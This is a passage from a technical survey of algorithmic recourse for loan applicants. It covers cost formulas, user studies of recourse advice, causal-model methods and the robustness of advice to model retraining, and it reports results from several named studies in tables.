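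Unless an expert sets different weights, both percentile formulas assume that passing the same share of the population is equally hard on every feature. They also assume it is equally hard for everyone who starts from the same place.

### Two audits from 2019

Ustun and colleagues used the maximum percentile shift to show that routine modelling choices can affect recourse without anyone noticing.

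One of these choices is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on the size of a model's weights that can push it to rely on fewer features. Modellers usually try several strengths and keep the one with the fewest errors on data held back from training. Ustun and colleagues trained nine logistic regressions on their 30,000 credit-card customers, with penalties ranging from 1 to 1,000. With weak penalties, every refused customer had recourse. As the penalty grew, the error rate barely changed, but features that people could change dropped out of the model and fewer customers had recourse. The median cost of recourse nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39, and this probably understates the effect because the median leaves out people with no recourse.

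They argue that someone who picked the model with the lowest error could have left some customers without recourse, when a model that was almost as accurate would have given it to everyone. They don't claim that regularisation harms recourse in general.

The other audit tested the effect of leaving a group out of the training data. Young adults in the United States often lack the credit history to get a loan, so lenders have few records of how they repay. Ustun and colleagues imitated this with data on 150,000 borrowers. They trained one model on 112,500 of them and a second on the same people without the 14,380 who were under 35, then set each model's threshold to approve 10% of people. Among young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The difference was smaller for other age groups. Both models had the same approval rate, permitted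 changes and cost formula, so the gap comes from the missing borrowers.

Both medians are probably too low, though, because the audit treated everything except age and number of dependants as changeable, including records of late payments. Under the full model, the changes listed for a typical 28-year-old include having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, a small change that no one should advise.

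### Whether people agree with the formulas

A cost formula is useful only if people find changes with a lower computed cost easier to make. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this on 362 Japanese workers interested in a car loan. Each submitted a profile of 16 items, such as job title, years of service and use of LinkedIn, for an imaginary application. Everyone received a rejection and five pieces of advice, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers based each piece of advice on the profile of someone who earned a third more, choosing some profiles close to the participant's own and others far from it.

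Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and whether they would carry it out. Distance made no difference to how reasonable they found the plans. One participant, advised to telework slightly more, wrote "Almost same" and gave the lowest score. Another, whose ten changes included rising from ordinary employee to company president, gave the highest score and commented that "the career is too different". Willingness to act was highest for the plans with the shortest distance, fell as distance increased, and then levelled off.

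Tominaga and colleagues conclude that these results cast doubt on the premise of recourse research. The ratings of reasonableness seem like weak evidence for that, since a cost formula is supposed to predict effort rather than how well a plan explains a refusal. The refusal also had nothing to do with the 16 items. The scenario's hidden rule rejected anyone who asked for more than a quarter of their annual income, and everyone had to ask for a third, so the participant who doubted that teleworking was the reason was correct.

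The results on willingness are a bigger problem, because if people are about equally reluctant to carry out any plan beyond a certain size, an algorithm won't get more of them to act by making a long plan slightly shorter. Tominaga and colleagues suggest setting firm upper limits on distance.

In another car-loan experiment, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima found that, among 534 participants, those who rejected the decision before seeing any advice later rated the advice less reasonable and less feasible. Some changed their minds when they thought the advice explained the lender's criteria or set out a realistic plan.

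Choudhury and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to choose between two ways of reversing an imaginary loan refusal, in 20 cases. In every case, plain distance favoured one option and a weighted distance favoured the other. The weights reflected the researchers' own view of what was hard. Participants agreed with plain distance 64% of the time, so the researchers' weights predicted their choices worse than no weights at all. Because the study included only cases where the two measures disagreed, the 64% doesn't show how well plain distance predicts choices in general.

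The participants also disagreed with each other. Two put credit score at nearly opposite ends of their rankings of what they would change. Another would rather move from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

### Learning what a change costs someone

If people differ this much, the obvious remedy is to ask them. Few people can say how many units of effort a raise would cost, so Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, have them compare features two at a time. They then fit a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning such comparisons into scores:

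$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

The score $\beta_i$ is higher for features that people prefer to change, so its negative, $-\beta_i$, can serve as the feature's weight. Suppose people choose paying down their credit cards over getting a raise three times out of four. The two features' scores, and therefore their weights, then differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

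The comparisons determine only the difference between the weights. Weights of 0.1 for utilisation and 1.2 for income fit the answers as well as weights of 5 and 6.1. But the first pair makes a raise 12 times as hard as a change in utilisation, and the second makes it only about a fifth harder. Someone still has to choose where the scale starts, and that choice can change which action is rated easiest.

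Choudhury and colleagues ran a two-day study with 41 people and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers. In the pilot, several participants had picked an option only because the other one demanded an absurdly large change, so the researchers also included personal limits. Their model discards any option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the one with the lowest distance under that person's own weights. It predicted 84% of choices correctly. Plain distance predicted 64% in the pilot, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that personal weights and limits matter.

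It is hard to get enough answers from people. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, tested popular cost functions and found that the Bradley-Terry ones did best, but only after large language models had supplied extra judgements in place of people. The researchers recommend doing this in practice to make up for the shortage, though the extra answers then come from a model and not from Ana.

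Another approach is to ask each person how hard different changes would be for them. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) report that a handful of questions led to advice that was easier to follow and more often valid than advice from methods that treat everyone alike. They also noted that nobody had properly tested recourse on real users, because that would require people who felt unfairly treated in a decision about their own lives. The later studies by Tominaga and colleagues and by Choudhury and colleagues haven't solved this, because their participants judged refusals they knew were imaginary.

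Applicants can also explore the options themselves. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *GAM Coach*, built a tool that lets people steer the search and ask what-if questions, and tested it on 41 American crowdworkers with data from the lending website LendingClub. According to Tominaga and colleagues, the study found that the actionable plans were those with fewer and more controllable changes. Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, add that participants liked having control but were occasionally confused by counterintuitive plans. Their own method asks people about their preferences instead of leaving them to experiment.

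A questionnaire may be enough if the aim is only to compare methods. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) describes one that asks people to rate how actionable a piece of information is. The ratings agreed with the choices of a separate group who compared the same pieces of information two at a time.

### Offering several options when the costs are unknown

A lender that knows nothing about Ana's preferences can offer her a set of options that covers many possibilities. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, draw a large number $M$ of possible cost functions at random and choose the set of options $S$ that minimises the Expected Minimum Cost:

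$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\;\min_{s\in S}\;\text{cost}_i(s;x)$$

For each cost function, only the cheapest option in the set counts, because a person will carry out just one.

Suppose the lender can show Ana two options and considers only two possibilities, that a raise takes her 3 units of effort or that it takes 1. A and D take 4 units either way, so offering both gives an average of 4, the same as offering A alone. B takes 5 units if a raise is hard and 3 if it is easy. If offered A and B, Ana would pick A (4 units) if raises are hard and B (3 units) if they are easy, for an average of 3.5. Replacing D with B is therefore better, even though B takes more effort than D if raises are hard.

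To generate a cost function, Yadav and colleagues pick a random subset of the changeable features and give each a random preference score. The cost of a change depends partly on how far it moves the feature's percentile and partly on how many steps it takes, such as the two steps from a high-school diploma to a master's degree. Features with higher preference scores have lower costs.

They then simulated users and counted how many received an option below a set cost. Their method gave such an option to up to 26 percentage points more users than the strongest competing methods. The simulation partly favoured the method, because the users' costs were of the same general kind as those it prepares for, but the result also held when the researchers made the two differ. Ratings by people are better evidence, and the raters preferred the method's advice 57% of the time and that of Ustun and colleagues'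 tool 25% of the time.

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) provides further evidence for offering more than one option. Participants acted as careers advisers to students who had failed to get an internship, choosing courses for them to take before reapplying. The participants could see the course timetable, which the system that generated the advice didn't take into account.

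With one counterfactual explanation, about as many students got in as with a plain list of the main reasons for the refusal, but they got in later when the timetable clashed with the recommended courses. Two counterfactual explanations raised the success rate, but when there was a clash, students still got in later than with the list of reasons. Most participants who saw counterfactual explanations concentrated on getting the student accepted and paid less attention to how long it would take. They also liked the list of reasons least.

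### Limits that differ from person to person

Audits normally give everyone the same limits on what they can change. Budde and colleagues studied what happens when those limits differ from person to person. They used artificial data modelled on German credit records, with four features that people can generally change (income, savings, loan amount and loan duration), and let each simulated person change only a random selection of them.

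One method tried was an exhaustive search over a grid of possible changes, which accepts only plausible targets. The other was a neural network trained to give advice quickly, which favours plausible targets but does not require them.

| Features each person can change | Exhaustive search: valid advice | Exhaustive search: average cost | Neural network: valid advice | Neural network: plausible targets |
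|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The exhaustive search tries everything on its grid, so its validity roughly measures feasibility. By that measure, a lender could report that 96% of refused people have a plausible way to get the loan, when the true figure would be 22% if each could change only one thing. The neural network appears to do better, but mostly by directing people towards unrealistic profiles.

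The average cost covers only the people who still get valid advice, so it rises by about a third and then stops rising. An auditor who looked at cost alone would miss most of the problem.

The limits are simulated, so the table can't show how many real applicants are in this position. To find out, Budde and colleagues suggest asking applicants to mark what they can't change before the search starts, and then rank or score the rest by difficulty. Without rankings, the neural network's recommendations required 85% of people to change the feature they least wanted to change. With rankings, that share fell to 3% to 4%. It fell less for the exhaustive search, from 61% to between 39% and 49%. But a ranking can't mark a change as impossible, so someone who ranks income last without marking it as unchangeable might still be advised to earn more. Overall averages can also hide gaps between groups,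 such as men and women, if their limits differ.

### Rerunning 27 methods

The inventors of most methods report results from their own experiments. Ahmed and colleagues reran 27 methods on four datasets and four types of model, keeping the published settings where they could. The table shows some of their results for the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Times are for a sample of up to 50 people.

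| Method | Validity, linear model | Validity, neural network | Average features changed, linear model | Seconds, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' 2017 search | 100% | 74% | 1.0 | 40 |
| DiCE | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 255 |
| Yadav and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 96 |
| CoGS | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 38% | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| ROAR | 100% | 88% | 7.0 | 28 |
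| LARR | 100% | 0% | 4.7 | 0.6 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall. CoGS does well here, but on census income data, the changes it recommended for the linear model were about twice as large as those from another method, TReX, which also worked for everyone. The clearest finding is that success on a linear model doesn't reliably predict success on a neural network. Each test had at most 50 people, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 100% to 38% is too large to be due to chance.

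Some of the figures look better than they should. ROAR, which aims to give advice that still works after the model changes, altered all seven features on average. Ahmed and colleagues take this to mean that people would have to change everything they can, but the seven appear to include age group, race and sex, which the benchmark lists as immutable. If so, ROAR's 100% validity includes advice that no one could follow.

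The distances also seem to be averaged over only the people for whom a method found valid advice. On the income data, the 2017 search had the shortest average distance of any method on the linear model, but it found valid advice for just 68% of people. A method can therefore have a shorter average distance because it fails on the hard cases.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to reproduce the methods' published results, counting a number as reproduced if their own came within 15% of it. They reproduced all 32 numbers for CFVAE, 59 of 70 for Yadav and colleagues' method, 36 of 72 for ROAR, and 57 of 132 for DiverseDist, which generates varied sets of options. For several other methods, including the 2017 search, they could only confirm on a small example that the method behaved as its inventors described.

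## When changing one thing changes others

Option B required Ana to reach an income of $50,000 and a utilisation of 60%. People often get a $10,000 raise by changing employers, and that would make option B fail just as it did option A. She would meet both of the option's requirements, but she would score 4 and the lender would refuse her again. After a job change, she would need to get her utilisation down to 50%.

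Following the advice can also take more effort than necessary. Suppose Ana gets the raise from her present employer, and the extra money lowers her utilisation by 10 percentage points because she puts less on her cards. She then has to pay off only another 10 points to reach 60%, so option B takes 4 units of effort instead of 5. Option C, which combined an income of $50,000, utilisation of 70% and one more year in the job, also falls to 4 units, because the raise alone brings her utilisation down to 70%. All four options now take the same effort. The flipset had seemed to show that Ana had to pay down her cards, but under option C she no longer does.

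Both errors arise because the search treats each feature as something Ana changes separately, while everything she leaves alone stays put.

### Searching over interventions

A structural causal model replaces that assumption with equations. It has one equation for each feature, which gives the feature's value from the other features that directly influence it and from an unobserved factor that stands for everything else. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph. Here is an invented model for Ana's lender, with income in units of $10,000 and utilisation in units of ten percentage points:

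$$\text{income}=U_1,\qquad \text{utilisation}=9-\text{income}+U_2,\qquad \text{years in job}=U_3$$

People who earn $40,000 typically use 50% of their credit limit, and each further $10,000 of income lowers that by 10 percentage points. $U_2$ is how far a person's utilisation is from what is typical for their income. The equations work in one direction only, so a raise lowers utilisation but paying off a card doesn't raise income.

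An intervention is an action that sets a feature from outside. In the model, it replaces that feature's equation with the new value and leaves the other equations as they were. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose searching over interventions instead of independent feature changes:

$$\min_{a}\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=+1,\quad x'=F_a\!\left(F^{-1}(x)\right),\quad a\in A(x)$$

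$F$ is the set of equations that turns unobserved factors into features, and $F^{-1}$ recovers the unobserved factors from the features. $F_a$ is the set of equations after action $a$ has replaced some of them. The middle condition therefore describes a three-step calculation. For a $10,000 raise, Ana's numbers are as follows.

1. Infer the unobserved factors from her present file. Her income gives $U_1=4$ and her time in the job gives $U_3=1$. Her utilisation is 8 where the typical value is 9 − 4 = 5, so $U_2=3$. For some reason that the file doesn't contain, perhaps a hospital bill, she uses 30 points more of her limit than most people on her income.
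2. Apply the intervention by replacing the income equation with income = 5.
3. Compute the new file. Utilisation becomes 9 − 5 + 3 = 7, or 70%, and she still has one year in the job. Her score is 10 − 7 + 1 = 4.

The raise alone therefore gives her 3 of the 4 points she needs. She could get the last point by staying in the job another year or by paying off enough debt to cut her utilisation by a further 10 percentage points.

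When the unobserved factor is added to the typical value, as here, it cancels out of the calculation. Ana's new utilisation is her old one plus the change the raise makes to the typical value, 8 + (4 − 5) = 7. So the lender needs to know how utilisation responds to income, but not why Ana's is high.

An applicant also needs to know whether a recommended change is a value to reach or an amount to add to whatever happens anyway. If Ana gets her raise and then pays off 20 points because option B listed a 20-point drop, she ends up at 50% with a score of 6, which is more than she needed. Karimi and colleagues give the example of someone who borrows from family to increase a bank balance. A calculation that fixes the balance at a set figure implies that the person stops saving from their salary, so Karimi and colleagues also provide an additive version, in which the person keeps saving and the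 borrowed money is added to the balance.

Their framework adds a third kind of feature to the actionable and the immutable, one that people can't change directly but that changes when other features do. A credit score, for example, changes when salary or savings do. The basic formulation assumes that each action sets one feature, so it has trouble with a new job, which sets both income and time in the job. They mention this case but leave it for later work.

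### When counterfactual explanations fail as recourse

Karimi and colleagues prove a condition under which someone can safely treat a counterfactual explanation as a list of things to do. In general, changing the listed features produces the promised profile, and so guarantees approval, only if no listed feature affects an unlisted one. Option A passes this test in Ana's model, because utilisation affects nothing else. A raise on its own fails it. When the condition isn't met, the person may still be approved, as happens when side effects help, but approval isn't guaranteed.

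An applicant could restore the guarantee by keeping every other feature unchanged. That may be impossible, or may take effort that the cost formula leaves out.

Side effects that work against the applicant can make the advice useless. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant who has an income of 1 and spends 0.5 needs to earn another 0.5 if spending stays the same. If spending instead rises by a fraction α of every extra unit of income, the applicant needs an extra 0.5/(1 − α), which is twice as much when α is one half. If α is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

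Applicants can reverse a refusal with less effort when improving one thing also improves another. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank would normally be told to raise the balance to $30,000, the nearest change that works. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. By the researchers' formula, the raise takes about half the effort of saving the $5,000.

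They also tried the method on four features from German credit data. The usual method's advice for one 32-year-old man was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period from 24 months to 22. Across 50 refused people, following the usual advice took on average 39% more effort than following the causal advice with a logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree.

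These reductions depend partly on what the formula counts. It counts only changes to the features people act on, so it leaves out the $3,000 the applicant saves after her raise, although she has to go without whatever she would have spent it on. In the German example, Karimi and colleagues fitted straight-line equations to the data and used the same equations to judge both kinds of advice.

### When nobody knows the equations

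All of this assumes that the lender has the right equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without those equations, no amount or type of data is enough to guarantee recourse in general, unless the action has no side effects.

An example adapted from Plečko and colleagues shows why. Suppose that $U_2$ is spread symmetrically around zero, so that each value is as common as its negative. In one world, Ana stays 30 points above the typical utilisation whatever she earns. In another, a raise reverses the sign of a person's $U_2$, so those who were 30 points above the typical utilisation end up 30 points below it. After the raise, Ana would have 70% utilisation and a score of 4 in the first world, and 10% utilisation and a score of 10 in the second. Yet lenders' records would look the same in both worlds. Even an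 experiment that gave raises to randomly chosen people would produce the same spread of utilisation in both, because it shows each person either with a raise or without one. The second world is far-fetched, but no such data can rule it out.

Karimi and von Kügelgen's team therefore replace the guarantee with a probability, using two methods that require the causal graph but not the equations. The individual method assumes that unobserved factors are added on and follow a bell curve. It fits a Gaussian process, a standard technique that gives a whole range of curves that could have produced the data, weighted by how plausible they are. Carrying out the three steps under all of these curves gives a range of possible outcomes for the applicant. The method then looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

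$$\mathbb{E}[h(x')]\ \ge\ 0.5+\gamma\sqrt{\text{Var}[h(x')]}$$

where $h$ is the lender's score on a scale from 0 to 1, with approval at 0.5. A larger γ demands a wider safety margin, which raises both the success rate and the cost.

The group method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It predicts the average outcome of an action for people who share the applicant's values for every feature the action doesn't influence. For a raise, it would ignore Ana's present utilisation and predict 40%, which is typical at $50,000. Her score would then be 7, compared with 4 from the three-step calculation.

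To test whether each method's actions really led to approval, the team invented equations for seven features based on the German data. The table shows results for two kinds of lending model. Cost is the distance between the old and new values, as a percentage of each feature's range.

| How the method gets its equations | Validity, linear model | Cost, linear model | Validity, neural network | Cost, neural network |
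|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true ones | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 11.0 |
| Fits one set of straight lines | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 11.0 |
| Fits one set of curves | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 11.1 |
| Averages over many curves (individual method) | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 11.7 |
| Uses the average for similar people (group method) | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 12.0 |

Fitting a single set of equations fails badly on the linear model, even though the recommended actions take almost the same effort as the right ones. This is probably because the action that takes the least effort only just reaches the decision boundary, so a small error in the equations can leave the applicant on the wrong side. The individual method avoids this but takes about 14% more effort. In a smaller test where the unobserved factors weren't additive, the individual method's validity fell to 95%, while the group method reached 100%.

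### When several graphs fit the data

Both methods still need someone to draw the arrows, and data often can't show which way they point. If high earners tend to have low utilisation, the records fit equally well with income lowering card use and with heavy card debt holding back people's income. For Ana, a raise and another year in the job are enough only if the arrow runs from income to utilisation, which gives her a score of 10 − 7 + 2 = 5. If it runs the other way, the raise leaves her utilisation at 80%, and she scores 4. Option A works in either case.

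Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, look for actions like A. They start from a Markov equivalence class, the set of all graphs that imply the same statistical independences and so can't be told apart using ordinary records. They fit Gaussian-process equations to each graph. Their strict method finds the action that takes the least effort among those that pass the test for approval under every graph. Such an action may not exist, so a relaxed method accepts one that passes under a chosen share of the graphs, all weighted equally.

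They tested both methods on 1,000 refused people per setting, in simulated worlds where they knew the true graph. In this table, coverage is the share of people for whom the method found an action. The relaxed method requires an action to work in 80% of the graphs.

| Features | Candidate graphs | Method | Coverage | Validity in the true world | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Strict | 90.6% | 98.9% | 1.33 |
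| 3 | 6 | Relaxed | 92.5% | 95.4% | 1.32 |
| 10 | 10 | Strict | 54.8% | 93.0% | 2.01 |
| 10 | 10 | Relaxed | 68.8% | 51.6% | 1.75 |
| 20 | 20 | Strict | 34.1% | 76.8% | 2.23 |
| 20 | 20 | Relaxed | 43.6% | 43.4% | 2.14 |

With 20 features, 436 people received advice under the relaxed rule and 341 under the strict rule, but only 184 would have succeeded under the relaxed rule, compared with 251 under the strict one. The relaxed rule lets an action fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph may be one of them. All 436 actions passed a fresh check against the fitted equations, so a lender that could test its advice only against its own models would have seen no problem.

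Li and colleagues also ran a loan simulation with the same seven features as the 2020 study. When people could act on their savings directly, the strict method did well. With four candidate graphs, it found an action for 93.7% of people at an average cost of 6.60, and 98.7% of those actions worked. Adding four graphs in which savings influence income, instead of the reverse, raised the average cost to 7.06 and hardly changed the share of people for whom the method found an action.

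When people couldn't act on their savings, coverage fell to 20.0% with four graphs and 1.9% with eight. Requiring approval under only half of the graphs raised coverage to 22.5% and 20.2%, and produced more real successes with eight graphs. The strict method could still help 19 people with eight graphs. Their average cost was 0.29, compared with 3.10 with four graphs, presumably because only those already close to approval were left.

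The strict method is therefore useful when applicants can act directly on the features that matter to the lender. When they have to rely on side effects, it often yields no recommendation, and a relaxed rule is only as good as the graphs and weights chosen for it. Li and colleagues suggest that a lender should report the candidate graphs under which its advice fails.

### Hidden conditions change before the next application

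The three-step calculation keeps Ana's $U_2$ unchanged, so it works out what her file would have looked like on the day of her refusal if she had earned more. But she will reapply months later, when the hospital bill may be paid off or her car may have broken down. Plečko and colleagues argue that earlier causal methods addressed the wrong question because they treated the returning applicant as the same unit with the same hidden conditions.

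Karimi and von Kügelgen's team had already made part of this criticism in 2020, when they wrote that the group method may be more appropriate if the hidden factors include circumstances that change between applications. But one of their two methods holds all of a person's hidden factors fixed, and the other discards whatever her file reveals about the ones that matter. Plečko and colleagues instead split the hidden factors into a part that stays with the person and a part that changes.

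Their example is a student resitting an exam. The score is

$$T = X + 2U_1 - U_2 + U_3$$

where $X$ is 1 for a student who goes to the teaching assistants' office hours and 0 for one who doesn't, and the hidden factors are ability, stress and sleep, each following a standard bell curve. The pass mark is 1. A student who skipped office hours and scored 0 would score exactly 1 by going, if nothing else changed, and so would be certain to pass. But only ability carries over to the resit, while stress and sleep are drawn again. Taking that into account, Plečko and colleagues calculate a 50% chance of passing. By the same arithmetic, a student who ignores the advice still has a chance of about 29%. The real effect of the advice is therefore to raise the chance from 29% to 50%.

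To calculate such chances for a loan, a lender needs to know how hidden factors change. Plečko and colleagues set out post-recourse stability conditions for this. For features that the action doesn't influence, the hidden factors must stay exactly as they were. For features that it does influence, the personal part of the hidden factors must stay the same, and the changing part must be a fresh draw from the same distribution as before. The conditions fail if, for example, people do better on a test simply because they have taken it before.

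The requirement that unaffected features keep their hidden factors seems too strong, given the criticism that motivated it. Paying down her cards wouldn't affect Ana's income, but she could still lose her job before she reapplies.

If the conditions hold, existing records show the range of outcomes to expect. The spread of utilisation among people who reach $50,000 will match the spread among those who already earn it. The records don't show where Ana will fall within that spread, so the method adds a number, τ, for how closely a person's rank before the action matches their rank afterwards. A τ of 1 means that everyone keeps the same rank, and 0 means that the old rank says nothing about the new one. (Technically, τ sets the strength of a Frank copula, a formula for linking two distributions.)

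Suppose that 90% of people earning $40,000 have lower utilisation than Ana. The table shows how a raise would affect her under the invented equations.

| Action | Approval if τ = 1 | Approval if τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise only | Certain refusal | More likely than not |
| Raise and another year in the job | Certain approval | About 90% |

### Learning from people who came back

A lender can't work out τ from records that show each person once, so Plečko and colleagues suggest trying several values to see how much the advice depends on it. They did this with data on 10,459 applicants for home equity credit. For refused people who had a high balance relative to their limit and had often paid late, they calculated the effect of improving both figures. As τ fell from 1 to 0.7, the range of possible scores after the action widened. The probability of approval also depended on τ.

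A lender can estimate τ from before-and-after records of the same people. These records are biased because approved people have no reason to change anything, so the method compares refused people's new ranks with their actual starting ranks, without assuming that those were evenly spread. It also tests whether the copula fits. If it doesn't, and the lender has plenty of such records, the lender can learn to predict each feature's new value directly from its old value and the old and new values of its causes. In the linear case, Plečko and colleagues prove that using the old values multiplies the variance of the prediction error by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the hidden factors before and after. A correlation of 0.8 would leave about a third of the variance, given enough records.

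The researchers had no real before-and-after records, so they simulated them from equations fitted to the credit data. With 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after ones, the test rarely rejected the copula when it was correct, and usually rejected it when they made everyone's rank improve after the action. In the second case, direct learning came closest to the true distribution of scores for 50 test applicants, followed by a method that ignored people's old values, and then the copula. The methods can therefore recover patterns that the researchers built into the data, but the experiment didn't measure how much of a real borrower's situation carries over from one application to the next.

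### What a lender could actually know

None of these studies followed real applicants who acted on the advice, and in all of them the researchers supplied the causal graph or the set of candidate graphs. For the home equity data, Plečko and colleagues sorted ten features into five groups and assumed that each group influences all the later ones. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't derive it from the data. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that records alone can't identify either the graph or the equations. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, adds that most real data come from observation, not experiments, and that each step towards statements about individuals needs stronger, often untestable assumptions.

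A lender knows some links for certain, because they follow from how it defines its features. Including these links requires no statistics and would be enough to prevent the refusal that Ana gets after changing employers. But the lender is unlikely to know how people behave, such as how much of a raise they put towards card debt.

Its best source for that is probably its own files on people who reapplied, which are the before-and-after records that the methods of Plečko and colleagues need. But people choose whether to reapply. The methods can correct for this when the choice depends on information in the file. If people mostly reapply after a problem the file doesn't record has gone away, the records will make the advice look more effective than it is.

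A cautious lender could recommend only changes that have no side effects, such as paying down cards while staying in the same job. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera object that this would needlessly restrict applicants by ruling out advice to look for better-paid work. Advice limited in this way also helps only those who can afford to pay down their cards on their present income.

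## Whether the advice still works when the applicant returns

Suppose Ana follows option A and spends eight months paying her cards down to 40% of her limit. Her score reaches 5, but the lender has raised its threshold to 6 by then and refuses her again. Paying down to 30% would have given her 6 points and the loan. With this buffer, the plan would have taken 5 units of effort instead of 4, and she would have wasted the extra unit if the threshold had stayed at 5.

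Option A is fragile because the easiest action only just reaches the decision boundary. If the boundary then moves against Ana at all, she is likely to be refused again.

### New data, new model

Lenders periodically retrain their models on newer records. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often retraining makes earlier advice fail. They trained a model, generated advice for the people it refused, trained a second model of the same type on newer or corrected data, and counted how often the second model would still refuse someone who had followed the advice. One test used bail records from 1978 and then 1980, and another used the German credit data before and after a correction. The table gives the share of advice that failed in some of their tests.

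| Model | Bail: 2017 search | Bail: Ustun and colleagues' tool | German credit: 2017 search | German credit: Ustun and colleagues' tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 96.6% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Support vector machine (also linear) | 100% | 3.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 0.05% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| XGBoost | 0.5% | 0% | 23.7% | 8.0% |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

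The failure rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, and results on one dataset don't predict those on the other. Accuracy doesn't predict the failure rate either. The two logistic regressions on the bail data were 94% and 95.4% accurate, yet the second would have refused almost everyone who followed the first one's advice. Advice from a causal method, which allows for side effects, can also fail. On the German data, it failed 96.1% of the time with a random forest and never with logistic regression.

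In a third test, the first model was trained on data from students in Jordan and the second on data from students in Kuwait, and at least 30% of the advice failed. This is weaker evidence, because a school wouldn't normally replace its model with one from another country.

Rawal and colleagues also prove that advice requiring less effort is more likely to fail, if changes to the model are as likely to help as to hurt. Methods that minimize effort therefore select the advice most likely to fail.

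Applicants' own circumstances can also change. If rising prices push up everyone's card balances, Ana might reach 40% in March but be back at 50% when she reapplies in December. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) finds that, under trends like this, both causal and non-causal advice can stop working. It proposes computing advice for a specific future date.

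### Planning for the worst plausible model

ROAR, one of the 27 methods that Ahmed and colleagues reran, comes from Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*. It looks for advice that would still work if the model changed in the way that hurts the applicant most:

$$x''=\arg\min_{x''\in\mathcal{A}}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\big(M_\delta(x''),1\big)+\lambda\,c(x,x'')$$

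Here $x$ is the applicant's present profile, $x''$ the recommended one, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of profiles the applicant could reach. The set $\Delta$ contains the plausible changes to the model, and $M_\delta$ is the model after change $\delta$. The loss $\ell$ is large when that model is far from approving $x''$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the cost $c$ matters. The program finds the model change that most increases the loss for the current advice, adjusts the advice in response, and repeats until the advice settles.

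Suppose Ana's lender might set its next threshold anywhere between 5 and 6 and award between 1.75 and 2.25 points per $10,000 of income. In the worst case for her, the threshold is 6 and her income earns 7 points instead of 8. To be safe, she would have to pay her cards down to 20%, which gives her a score of 7 − 2 + 1 = 6. That takes 6 units of effort, 50% more than option A.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on the German credit data, Californian small-business loans from different years, and data on students at two Portuguese schools. In each case they trained a logistic regression on the first part of the data and checked ROAR's advice against a second model trained on the rest.

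| Data | 2017 search: still valid | Cost | Ustun and colleagues' tool: still valid | Cost | ROAR: still valid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 54% | 1.02 | 53% | 0.85 | 94% | 3.13 |
| Small-business loans | 31% | 3.57 | 16% | 1.50 | 98% | 3.14 |
| Schools | 29% | 8.37 | 43% | 5.29 | 67% | 10.88 |

ROAR's advice took between two and nearly four times as much effort to follow as advice from Ustun and colleagues' tool, but far more of it still worked on the second model. ROAR did less well with a neural network on the German data, where only 78% of its advice worked on the first model and 72% on the second.

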